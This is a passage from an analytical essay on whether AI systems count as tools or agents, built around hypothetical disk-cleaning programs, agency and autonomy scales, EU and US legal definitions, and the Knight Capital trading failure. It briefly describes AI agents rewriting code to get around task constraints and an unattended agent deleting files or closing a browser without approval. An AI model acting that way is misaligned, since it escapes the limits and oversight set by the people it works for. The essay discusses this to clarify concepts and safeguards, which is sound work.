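This criterion depends on what makes a goal one's own, which is hard to say. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, the person who first proposed the criterion immediately doubted it, because evolution set human beings' goals. They also asked how, inside a machine, a tool ordered to pursue a goal would differ from an agent programmed to pursue the same one. If the code and the goal are identical, the machine will behave the same way whoever supplied the goal.

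A mesa-optimizer would be an especially hard case, because it is unclear whether anyone set the unintended goal it acquired in training. Rehak attributes unexpected behaviour in current systems to complex randomness or error, and doesn't extend the argument to a possible AGI.

Other philosophical accounts of agency leave out where goals come from. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes a profile by the philosopher Leonard Dung with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can score highly on some and poorly on others, and none of the five concerns who chose the goal.

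Ranisch and Salloch also mention reports of AI agents that rewrote code to get around the constraints of a task. People had set the goals, but nobody had told the agents to reach them that way. Version 4 could do something similar by deleting a two-day-old file. The owner set the goal of having 20% of the disk free, but the model chose which file to delete.

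## Clear and unclear cases, and the scales that rank them

A pocket calculator is a clear case of a tool. It does a sum when somebody presses the keys, and changes nothing but its own screen. At the other extreme, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, imagine a "CEO-AI" that runs an entire business by itself, setting the company's objectives, allocating its resources and negotiating with suppliers. Nearly every definition covered so far counts the CEO-AI as an agent but not the calculator. The exceptions are Russell and Norvig's, which includes the calculator if key presses count as perception, and Rehak's, which excludes any machine that gets its purposes from people.

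The definitions agree about these two systems because the calculator has almost none of the properties they mention and the CEO-AI has almost all of them. Most systems in between are hard to classify, either because they have a property only to some degree or because they have one property and lack another.

### Removing one approval at a time

Suppose that Version 3, the language model that needs the owner's approval for every command, can use 100 kinds of command. One day the owner lets it measure folders without approval. The next day the owner does the same for listing files, and so on. After 100 days no command needs approval, so the program has become Version 4. If Version 3 is a tool and Version 4 is an agent, it seems arbitrary to pick any one day as the day it changed, because the program was almost the same the day before.

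This resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make a heap, so even a million grains are not a heap. The argument also works in reverse. A million grains are a heap, and removing one never seems to matter, so a single grain is a heap too. In the same way, someone could argue that Version 4 is still a tool, or that Version 3 was already an agent.

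Most philosophers who study the puzzle think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about what it is. Some believe that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, which nobody can discover. Others believe that the meaning of "heap" leaves a range of numbers undecided. Both views still distinguish a single grain from a heap. Likewise, a blurred boundary between Versions 3 and 4 doesn't show that they are the same. The owner can save any file by refusing a command on day 0, but gets no chance to refuse on day 100.

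The puzzle also fits agents less well than heaps. It needs a series of very small changes in a property that decides whether the word applies, and the word has to be true at one end and false at the other. By Kenton and colleagues' test, Version 3 was arguably an agent from the start, so it didn't become one at any point in this series. Some steps are also larger than others. Letting a model delete files without asking could destroy the owner's thesis, while letting it measure folders risks little. If the owner gave up control of deletion on day 57, that day is a sensible place to draw a line.

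### Properties that come apart

Small steps don't explain why Version 2, the nightly script, and Version 3 are so hard to rank. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* describes another way for a word to lack a clear boundary. "Bald" depends on one quantity, the density of hair on someone's head, while "religion", an example from the philosopher William Alston, depends on several criteria. An activity that meets all of them is a religion and one that meets none is not, but the word neither applies nor fails to apply to an activity that meets about half.

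The owner of the disk already knows that Version 2 acts unattended and that Version 3 chooses its means. More measurement can't settle a case like that, because the open question is how much each property should count.

### What the scales measure

Since 2023, several groups have broken agency into separate properties that a system can have to different degrees. In OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They describe systems as having degrees of "agenticness", which has four components. *Goal complexity* is how hard the system's goals would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals it can handle. *Environmental complexity* includes how many domains, people and external tools are involved, and for how long. *Adaptability* is how well the system copes with the unexpected. *Independent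 execution* is how far it can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that can drive itself under certain conditions has more independent execution than a traditional car.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also list four characteristics:

- *Underspecification* is how far a system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions about how to do it.
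- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a human in the loop.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

A literature review illustrates increasing agency. With a search engine, the user types queries, chooses papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system does all this itself, given only the topic.

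Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they think corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product. This reason is odd because none of the four characteristics measures how far a system's effects spread. Underspecification would better explain why the robots lack agency, since a robot that repeats a programmed movement has exact instructions, as does Version 2.

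The report by Toner and colleagues, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also lists four characteristics. Two of them, the complexity of the goals and of the environment, are close to OpenAI's. *Independent planning and adaptation* is the ability to make and revise a plan instead of following steps specified by someone else. *Direct action* means acting in the environment instead of giving a person information or recommendations. This is Karnofsky's distinction, but the report treats it as a matter of degree.

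CSET's examples show that the characteristics can vary independently. A chatbot that advises a hacker scores low on direct action, however good its advice is. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II is more agentic than the chess computer Deep Blue, mainly because StarCraft II and its goals are more complicated. Deep Blue also scores lower on independent planning because its designers gave it a database of openings and endgames. Both programs play without human help, but they can act only within their games.

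Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted its levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it.
- *Goal complexity* rises from no goal, through a single goal that the system pursues directly, to many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order. At the top, the system can generate goals of its own.
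- *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do, from one task to everything the human mind can do.

They use a table to score efficacy. A system that only observes scores 0. Any other system gets 1, 2 or 3 points for how much it can change its environment, plus 0 if that environment is a simulation, 1 if it affects the world only through people, or 2 if it acts on physical objects itself. Independence from humans therefore counts towards both autonomy and efficacy in their framework. For example, both can rise if a medical system stops advising doctors and starts giving treatments itself.

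*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a single scale with five levels. At the first level, a program just prints what a model produces. At the second, the model decides which of two branches the program follows. At the third, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it controls which step comes next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. People give up more control with each level.

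The ladder mostly ranks systems by how much they decide that programmers would otherwise fix in code beforehand. Its sample code includes no approval prompts, so Versions 3 and 4 would apparently share a rung. Removing the prompts gives the system more freedom, but not the kind the ladder ranks.

| Scale | Where independence from humans comes in |
|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | One of four components: independent execution |
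| Chan and colleagues | One of four characteristics: directness of impact |
| Toner and colleagues | Mainly in one of four characteristics: direct action |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | One of four dimensions, autonomy, and part of another, efficacy |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The whole scale, but mainly as independence from programmers |

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) gives a competing list of three properties, in which independent operation appears alongside preference rigidity and goal persistence. Feng and colleagues proposed levels of autonomy in 2025 that are based only on independence and rank agents by the role left to the user.

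Two scales of autonomy can measure different things. *Agents of Chaos (2026)* describes language-model agents that send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but puts them only at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. To reach level 3, an agent must also recognise when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person. *ASTELD* places OpenClaw, which runs commands by itself, as high as level 4 out of 5 on another scale, where that level means carrying out complex goals from start to finish. An agent that learned to ask for help at the right moments could therefore move up the scale in *Agents of Chaos*, even though it would involve people more often.

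### Six systems on four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems, including Waymo's self-driving cars. The table uses their scores for Waymo's cars. The scores for the other five systems are based on their descriptions of the levels.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Route planner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
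| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding assistant that asks before each command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unattended language-model agent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The last two rows start from their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (3, 3, 4 and 3) and change only the autonomy score. The coding assistant gets a 2 because its user has to stay engaged. The unattended agent gets a 4 because it does whole jobs alone, though its owner can still step in. Newer models might deserve more than a 3 for generality, but that would raise both rows' scores equally.

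The calculator's efficacy score of 2 looks too high. The scoring table gives at least a 2 to anything that has even a minor effect through people, so the calculator ties with ChatGPT-3.5 and scores higher than AlphaGo, which gets a 1 because it acts only inside a simulated game. One could argue that a calculator has no effect of its own and should get a 0, but it ranks last overall among these six either way.

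Some of the systems are easy to rank. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. Applied to agency, this puts the unattended agent above the coding assistant, because it has more autonomy and the same scores for everything else. The principle ranks 12 of the 15 possible pairs. It leaves three unranked:

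- **The thermostat and the route planner.** The thermostat has more efficacy because it switches the heating on itself, but the route planner has the more complex goal.
- **The car and the coding assistant.** The car has more autonomy and efficacy, but the assistant is more general.
- **The car and the unattended agent.** The car has more efficacy, and the agent is more general.

The ranking of these pairs depends on how much each dimension counts. If all four count equally and their levels are added, the car and the unattended agent tie at 14. Counting efficacy double puts the car ahead 18 to 17, while counting generality double instead puts the agent ahead 17 to 16. With equal weights, the thermostat and the route planner also tie, at 6, and they stay tied unless efficacy and goal complexity get different weights. The car scores 14 to the coding assistant's 12, and generality would have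 to count more than three times as much as each other dimension to reverse that order.

Leaving out a dimension gives it no weight. Shavit and colleagues consider a system's agenticness conceptually distinct from the generality of its capabilities, although they count the range of goals it can achieve toward agenticness. Without the last column, the car ranks above both the coding assistant and the unattended agent.

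The thermostat fits two levels of autonomy. It gets a 1 because level 1 describes a system that does a single automated task. But it also fits level 5, which describes a system that can do all its tasks without oversight, because it does its only task without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel presumably didn't intend level 5 to include thermostats. If someone gave the thermostat a 5, it would rank above the car in autonomy, and the number of unranked pairs would rise from three to six. The same ambiguity affects a daemon like cron, which does a narrow job without anyone's help.

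The totals are also less meaningful than they look, because the levels give only an order. The step from level 3 to level 4 in efficacy may not be as big as the step from level 2 to level 3 in generality. Renumbering the efficacy levels as 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 would keep their order, but the car would then outscore the unattended agent by 15 to 14.

In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) examine this problem for concepts in general. A country's level of democracy, for example, depends on its elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its courts. They discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about dimensions that have no common measure. Roughly, any method of combining such dimensions that meets a list of reasonable-looking conditions must let some of them settle every comparison and ignore the rest.

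Hedden and Nebel reject the conclusion that one thing can never be more democratic, or more of an agent, overall than another. They think the theorem relies on too strict a view of what we can learn from measurements, and they are sympathetic to the view that any two things can be compared overall. But they don't offer a method, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept. So there may well be a correct ranking of the car and the unattended agent, but we can't get it from the four scores alone.

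### Dropping the words or drawing a line

One response is to describe a system's properties instead of asking whether it is an agent. The word "agent" has become less informative. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System (2026)* uses "AI agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. By that definition, a language model that only labels files as replaceable or irreplaceable is an agent.

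Separate scores are also more useful than a total for choosing safeguards. The car and the unattended agent both total 14, but a test track is little use for checking an agent that sends email. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that autonomy should determine how closely people monitor a system, and efficacy how strictly they contain it. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people want, and generality affects whether one industry's rules are enough.

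*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)*, a study of how people judge AI's causal role, uses "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. But it explains that its scenarios vary only autonomy and keep efficacy, goal complexity and generality the same, so readers can tell which property the results are about.

The opposite response is to keep a yes-or-no category, because some decisions have only two outcomes. *The AI Agent Index (2025)*, a catalogue of agents, must either include a system or leave it out. It adopts the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues and covers systems that show a combination of them "to some significant degree". This criterion turns a scale into a category without specifying how much is significant.

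Law often sets precise boundaries for vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of using "child" to mean anyone under eighteen. The ordinary word has no such boundary, so people choose the cut-off for a special purpose rather than discover it. They can judge their choice by whether it is simple, stays close to ordinary usage and proves fruitful.

By that standard, a clear cut-off can still be a bad one. *Mind The Gap (2026)* criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for defining "agentic AI" as a system that coordinates several agents. Version 4 uses only one model, so it would not qualify even if it could delete every file on the disk. Several models that only exchanged messages might qualify, though they could do very little. Agents are easy to count, but their number is the wrong test if the rule is about what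 a system can do by itself.

The two responses are compatible, since a rule can set a clear threshold for one property without using the word "agent". The EU AI Act, for instance, sorts systems by risk. A company that wants to avoid losing files could require backups for any program that deletes them without approval, which would cover Versions 2 and 4. If the company also wants to know how its programs handle unusual instructions, it could require tests for any program that chooses its own means, which would cover Versions 3 and 4 but not Version 2.

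## Whether running without human intervention makes a system an agent

The case for calling an unattended tool an agent fits into three lines:

1. Anything that acts on the world without a person approving each action is an agent.
2. A tool that runs unattended acts on the world without a person approving each action.
3. Therefore, a tool that runs unattended is an agent.

The conclusion follows if lines 1 and 2 are true. Line 2 is true of Version 2, the nightly script that deletes old files, but not of every unattended tool. If the owner put Version 1 in a crontab, it would email a list of old files every night without deleting any. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* might have called even that an agent, since their examples of agents were the robot that cleaned their living room and scripts that check on servers and send an email under certain conditions.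 Sending an email changes something in the world, but so does displaying a route on a screen. If that counts as acting, Google Maps acts too, and Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and executing disappears.

Line 1 is harder to assess, because it depends on what people want the word "agent" to do.

### Factory robots and trading programs

Karnofsky had argued that software naturally makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives many counterexamples, including computer memory and car engines. Factory robots move themselves instead of suggesting movements to a worker, and high-frequency trading programs place their orders within microseconds.

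Yudkowsky thought that only a small part of software makes suggestions, and that people overestimate how much does because that is the part they see. In other software, he thought, human advice usually takes too much effort to get or helps too little. He was describing what programmers build, but commenters soon began discussing what the word "agent" means.

One of them thought most of this software fitted neither of Karnofsky's categories, and instead proposed the model-based definition, in which an agent chooses actions based on their predicted results. They classed all of Yudkowsky's examples as tools under that definition, though they admitted they didn't know enough about trading programs to be sure.

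Another commenter replied that factory robots and trading programs are "definitely agent AI", because they act directly on the world and no human approves their decisions. A welding robot, for example, moves three millimetres to the left when its code specifies it, rather than recommending the move to a human. The trading program even has a utility function, which is profit. The commenter hesitated only because both systems are so stupid. The robot has hardly any freedom of movement, and the trading program can't consider starting a business instead. The commenter took this as a reason to doubt that the systems are intelligent, but still considered them agents.

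The first commenter then conceded that both are clearly agents by Karnofsky's definition, and asked why they should be agents by the model-based one.

The commenter's original verdict of "neither" fit the welding robot better than that concession did, because the robot, like Version 2, executes without calculating which action would be best.

Trading programs that run without human intervention don't all choose their actions by predicting the results. Suppose two such programs each have to sell 10,000 shares. One sells all of them as soon as the price reaches $50, without predicting the results. The other predicts that a single large order would push the average price down to $49.80, while ten smaller orders would fetch an average of $49.95. It places the ten orders because their predicted proceeds are higher, at $499,500 instead of $498,000.

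### What each side has to accept

If acting without approval is enough to make a system an agent, then both trading programs are agents, and so are cron, a thermostat, an automatic sprinkler and a mousetrap. Yudkowsky's example of computer memory is the most awkward for this definition. Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, runs on a phone that constantly moves data around in memory without approval, so the tool would need an agent in order to run.

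Someone could accept all of this, since Russell and Norvig's definition is about as broad. But the owner of the disk would learn very little from hearing that Version 4 is an agent, because the nightly script and the operating system that runs them both would be agents too. We could exclude the mousetrap by requiring an agent's actions to be important, varied, or clever, but then running unattended would no longer be enough to make a system an agent.

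A commenter in a later discussion suggested such a requirement, saying that the only definition of an agent relevant to AI safety is something that affects the outside world without explicit instructions to do so. Version 4 fits this definition because nobody told it to compress the recordings, but Version 2 doesn't because its one line of code specifies exactly which files to delete.

The model-based definition also has uncomfortable results. A trading program that follows a rule counts as a tool, even if it loses its owner's savings overnight. Two programs that place identical orders can fall into different categories, and an observer may have to study the code to tell them apart. These results are easier to accept. Calling a program a tool does not imply that it is harmless, since a chainsaw is also a tool.

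The words "each action" in line 1 are also ambiguous. The commenter who proposed the model-based definition imagined a self-driving car that shows its passenger a route, waits for the passenger to accept it, and then follows narrow rules about red lights and obstacles. They thought approving the route was the crucial step, because the car would then do nothing too crazy without permission. A person approved the action if it is the whole journey, but if each turn of the steering wheel is an action, the car performs thousands that nobody approved.

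The same is true of the disk programs. The owner of Version 2 approved one rule, which then applied to every file. When somebody runs Version 1 by hand, the computer still looks up thousands of file dates without anyone approving each lookup. Every program runs unattended if we divide its work into small enough actions, but none does if we count the whole run as one action, because somebody started it. Anyone making the argument therefore has to say how large an action is, and that choice will often determine the answer.

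American law has a definition under which running unattended is enough to make a program an agent. The E-SIGN Act, a law on electronic signatures, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual at the time". Read literally, this includes Version 2. The breadth makes sense for a law on electronic signatures. If a company's software accepts an order at night, a court needs to know whether the order counts even though no employee saw it, which is a separate question from how the software decided to accept it.

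For most other purposes, running unattended does not by itself make a system an agent. Version 2 can count as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's broad definition, but even they excluded a payroll program that starts itself every month.

### An employee who needs a signature for everything

Version 3's language model can't run a command until the owner agrees, so Version 3 would not be an agent if agents had to run without human intervention.

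Suppose a company hires a buyer and requires a manager's signature on every order. The buyer compares suppliers, notices that the cheapest one often delivers late, and writes an order to another. When the manager refuses to sign, the buyer works out why and submits a different order. The buyer is plainly an agent even while every order needs the manager's signature. Similarly, when the owner won't let Version 3 compress the recordings, it suggests an external drive instead.

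The buyer does a great deal without a signature, such as phoning suppliers and choosing which catalogues to read, but that isn't what makes the buyer an agent. The buyer would still be an agent if the company required a signature for every phone call and every catalogue.

A better objection is that the buyer, like the accountant in the earlier example, also has goals outside the job. This objection relies on a criterion from the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, namely whose goals a system serves. But permission to sign orders wouldn't by itself change whose goals the buyer pursues, so this criterion doesn't support the view that needing approval stops Version 3 from being an agent.

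Classifying a program by whether a person approves its commands also gives odd results. Suppose the owner of Version 3 reads every command carefully on Monday, then clicks "approve" without looking on Tuesday. If approval counts only when the owner has read the command, the program was a tool on Monday and an agent on Tuesday, although nothing in it changed. If a click is enough, it was a tool on both days, although no person checked its commands on Tuesday.

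A system that asks for approval does so without first getting approval to ask. Version 3 displays "Empty the 15 GB cache?" before anyone has approved showing that prompt. A second prompt could ask whether to show the first, but nobody would have approved the second. An agent therefore has to produce at least one output that no person has checked beforehand. Running unattended is necessary in this weak sense, but Version 1 also meets the condition when it prints its list.

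*ASTELD* counts a system as an agent only if it can act without approval. Definitions like this are useful for describing what a system is permitted to do, but confusing in a discussion of how it makes decisions.

### Five roles for the user

Running unattended might still make a system more of an agent, even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give a reason to doubt this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines agency and autonomy separately. Agency, in their definition, is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" used loosely enough to include machines. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

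Two of their examples show that agency and autonomy can vary separately. One agent can call only a calculator, so there is very little it could intend to do, and its agency is low. Its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large numbers of calculations without supervision. The other agent has many tools but deliberately asks its user for feedback before continuing, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

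They then divide autonomy into five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on ability, they describe the same imaginary agent at every level, with the same model, tools and computer. At each level, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
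| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user about preferences. The user can pause it and send comments, but may not be able to take over. |
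| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent never asks. The user can read a log or press an emergency off-switch. |

Version 4 is at level 5 if its owner can only watch it or stop it. Version 3 is harder to place. Its owner approves every command, which Feng and colleagues treat as a sign of low autonomy, but the model makes the plan, which would be the user's job at level 1. Version 2 runs with as little human involvement as anything at level 5, but it isn't an agent and has no level, because Feng and colleagues count software as an AI agent only if it includes an AI model.

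They also give an example in which an observer can learn little about what a system can do from its level. Suppose a company's safety rules treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. An agent at level 5 earns money by itself. An agent at level 4 fails to, but only because it stops to ask for approval. They argue that if a user could get the same result with one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

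Agency and autonomy overlap more than the examples suggest. The paper's definition of agency includes carrying out an intention, and an agent that needs permission for everything is less able to do that. The paper puts approval under autonomy, but one could argue that it belongs under both. The overlap is smaller if agency is only a matter of how a system chooses.

Their "user" can also be another AI system. Suppose a language model manages the disk by starting a subagent and reviewing each of its commands. The subagent has little autonomy by their definition, since its user is involved at every step, but both models could work all night without a human. Autonomy in this sense is therefore not the same as running without human intervention.

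Finally, the test they propose for measuring autonomy makes an agent's level depend partly on its ability. An evaluator first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, and classes it as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it doesn't, the evaluator repeats the tasks with more and more help from a user until it does. If Version 4 ran on a weak model that couldn't find enough space until the owner mentioned the recordings, the test would give it a lower level than the same program with a better model, though neither ever asks for permission. The test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas their definition concerns how much user involvement its developers designed it to have.

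### When something happens that nobody foresaw

A better argument that running unattended adds agency is that nobody is there to deal with situations the designers didn't foresee. The system has to deal with them itself or fail.

Suppose Version 3 tries to empty the cache and gets an error because the browser is using some of the files. It proposes closing the browser. The owner has a half-finished tax form open in a tab, so they refuse, save the form and close the browser themselves. Version 4 gets the same error at 2:31 a.m. It can close the browser and lose the form, leave the cache alone and compress more recordings, or give up. Whichever it does, the model makes a decision that the owner would have made in Version 3.

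Version 4 therefore makes more of the final decisions, but its model has the same ability to weigh options as the one in Version 3. Similarly, a deputy manager makes more decisions in a week when the manager is ill, but doesn't become any better at making them. Whether making more final decisions amounts to more agency depends on what one is measuring. On Shavit and colleagues' scale, it counts towards agency, while Feng and colleagues would count it as autonomy.

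Removing the person can also lead developers to build a different system. In the example of the economic report, the level 4 agent needs a key to use an analysis tool, so it asks the user for one. It changes the analysis only if the user has no key and doesn't want to get one. At level 5 there is nobody to ask. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent as trying one solution after another, or changing its approach to avoid the obstacle. To turn the first agent into the second, a developer has to give it something else to do when it has no key, and the ability to find a way around an obstacle is part of agency by almost any definition.

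So a system that runs unattended may need agency, but running unattended doesn't guarantee that it has any. Version 2 of the script ran unattended, and it deleted the unexpected photographs from 2019 without detecting a problem.

A system that follows fixed rules can run without human help if nothing unexpected happens. Cron can run for years because its programmers worked out in advance what it should do when the clocks change. A factory can prevent surprises for a welding robot by delivering identical parts to the same spot and keeping people behind a fence. Feng and colleagues note that an agent without much ability can still work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. The more an environment varies, the less a fixed rule can achieve without help, and the more a system working alone has to choose for itself. That would explain why autonomy and agency often appear together, even though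 a system can have one without the other.

### Karnofsky on skipping the review

In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky suggests that people let a tool skip specific steps in the review of its requests for data once it is clear that those steps work as intended. He wanted them to do this by experiment, separately for each area of work.

His plan for examining AIXI's policies before anyone used them ended similarly. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he wrote that people would repeat the process until they were confident that the policies were reliably safe, "at which point more automation may be called for".

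A tool that no longer has to ask permission may become an agent for part of its work. Suppose Karnofsky's disk program needs to know which recordings have copies on an external drive, and asks permission each time it reads the drive's index. After 50 requests without a problem, the owner tells it to stop asking. By Karnofsky's definition, the program is now an agent when it collects data, because it calculates that reading the index would help and then reads it. It is still a tool when it gives advice, because it only reports its plan for the disk.

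He might have disliked that description, since letting the program read an index by itself doesn't give it a new aim or change how it writes its reports. Reading the index could also be one of the safe look-ups he allowed from the start. A test compression would be a harder case because it writes a new file to the disk.

If "more automation" includes carrying out the plan for the disk, the program is clearly an agent by Karnofsky's own definition. He could accept this without contradicting himself, because he wanted people to start with a tool, not to build only tools. They would learn from experiments with it instead of trying to work out a theory of safe agents before they had a working system to test.

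By his definition, then, removing human review turns a tool into an agent only if the tool was already comparing actions. Connecting Google Maps to a car would make Google Maps an agent, but adding `-delete` to the `find` command and putting it in a crontab would not make `find` one.

It is also unclear how much experience is enough to show that a step works. A step that goes wrong 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of going right 50 times in a row. The owner also learns little from the 50 requests about a drive with a different layout. Karnofsky's insistence on going area by area suggests he had this in mind, but he didn't explain how people would recognise when a new situation falls outside the area they had tested.

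### Operating without human intervention in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to "AI systems" rather than "agents", but its definition of an AI system includes operating without human intervention. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition.

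The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a necessary condition for being an AI system. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and they require very little autonomy. A system counts as autonomous even if people enter all its input manually, as long as it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The guidelines exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Version 3 is therefore autonomous in this sense, even though it can't run a command by itself, because the model produces each proposal without the owner dictating it.

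Autonomy is not sufficient, however. Recital 12 excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which nearly describes Version 2. The European Commission's examples of excluded systems include one similar to Version 1, a database search for every customer who bought a certain product in the last month. The Commission also describes the capacity to infer as key to bringing about autonomy, so one could argue that a daemon with a fixed rule has no autonomy in the Act's sense, however long it runs alone. Its legal status is the same either way, because the exclusion still applies.

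Removing human intervention can change how a system's output is classified under the Act. A recruitment system that suggests whom to hire produces recommendations, which people then evaluate. If the company applies the suggestions automatically, the guidelines classify them as decisions, which they describe as involving no human intervention. This change is close to Karnofsky's step from reporting to executing. But the Act lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs, so the software is an AI system either way. The European Commission treats the level of autonomy as a consideration for providers designing human oversight, since systems that need little or no intervention may bring additional risks.

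The American and European definitions classify the four disk programs differently. The E-SIGN Act's definition depends on whether a person reviews what the program does, so the unattended programs, Versions 2 and 4, are electronic agents, while Version 3 is not as long as its owner reviews every command. The EU's definition depends on how the program arrives at its output. Versions 3 and 4 are AI systems because they use a language model, which learned from data how to respond. Versions 1 and 2 are not, because a person wrote their rules.

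The European definition of an AI system doesn't separate tools from agents either. The guidelines list a chess program that uses the minimax method among the systems that may fall outside the Act. Minimax looks ahead through possible moves and replies, assuming that each player will choose the best one available. The program selects every move by predicting what will follow from it, so it is an agent by the model-based definition even if it isn't an AI system under European law.

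## What changes for safety when no human checks each step

A program that runs unattended can do great damage whether or not it is an agent. On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, mistakenly traded hundreds of millions of shares in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

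### One server out of eight

The program was called SMARS. When a customer placed an order, SMARS sent smaller orders to stock exchanges until it had traded the full amount. It followed fixed rules, and nobody approved the smaller orders one by one. The mistake had been years in the making:

- In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted how many shares it had already traded. Power Peg needed this count to know when to stop, but nobody tested it after the change.
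- In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
- From July 27, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.

On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting switched on Power Peg, which in very simplified form worked like this:

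```
while shares_traded < shares_ordered:
    send a smaller order
```

If a customer wants 1,000 shares and each smaller order is for 100, the loop should stop after ten orders. Without a working count, `shares_traded` stays at zero and the loop never stops. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. From these, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without having. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

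Knight's staff had several chances to catch the mistake. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The account also held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then switched on Power Peg there too.

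Like Version 2, the nightly script that deletes files, SMARS had no choice in what it did. It applied a rule without predicting the results, so it is a tool by the model-based definition. Having a person approve each order wouldn't have been a realistic safeguard, since nobody can read 1,500 orders a second. The SEC criticised Knight for not having a second technician check the installation and for lacking automatic controls. One such control would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, and another would have stopped trading when the firm's total exposure passed a limit.

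### Failures that nobody wrote into the code

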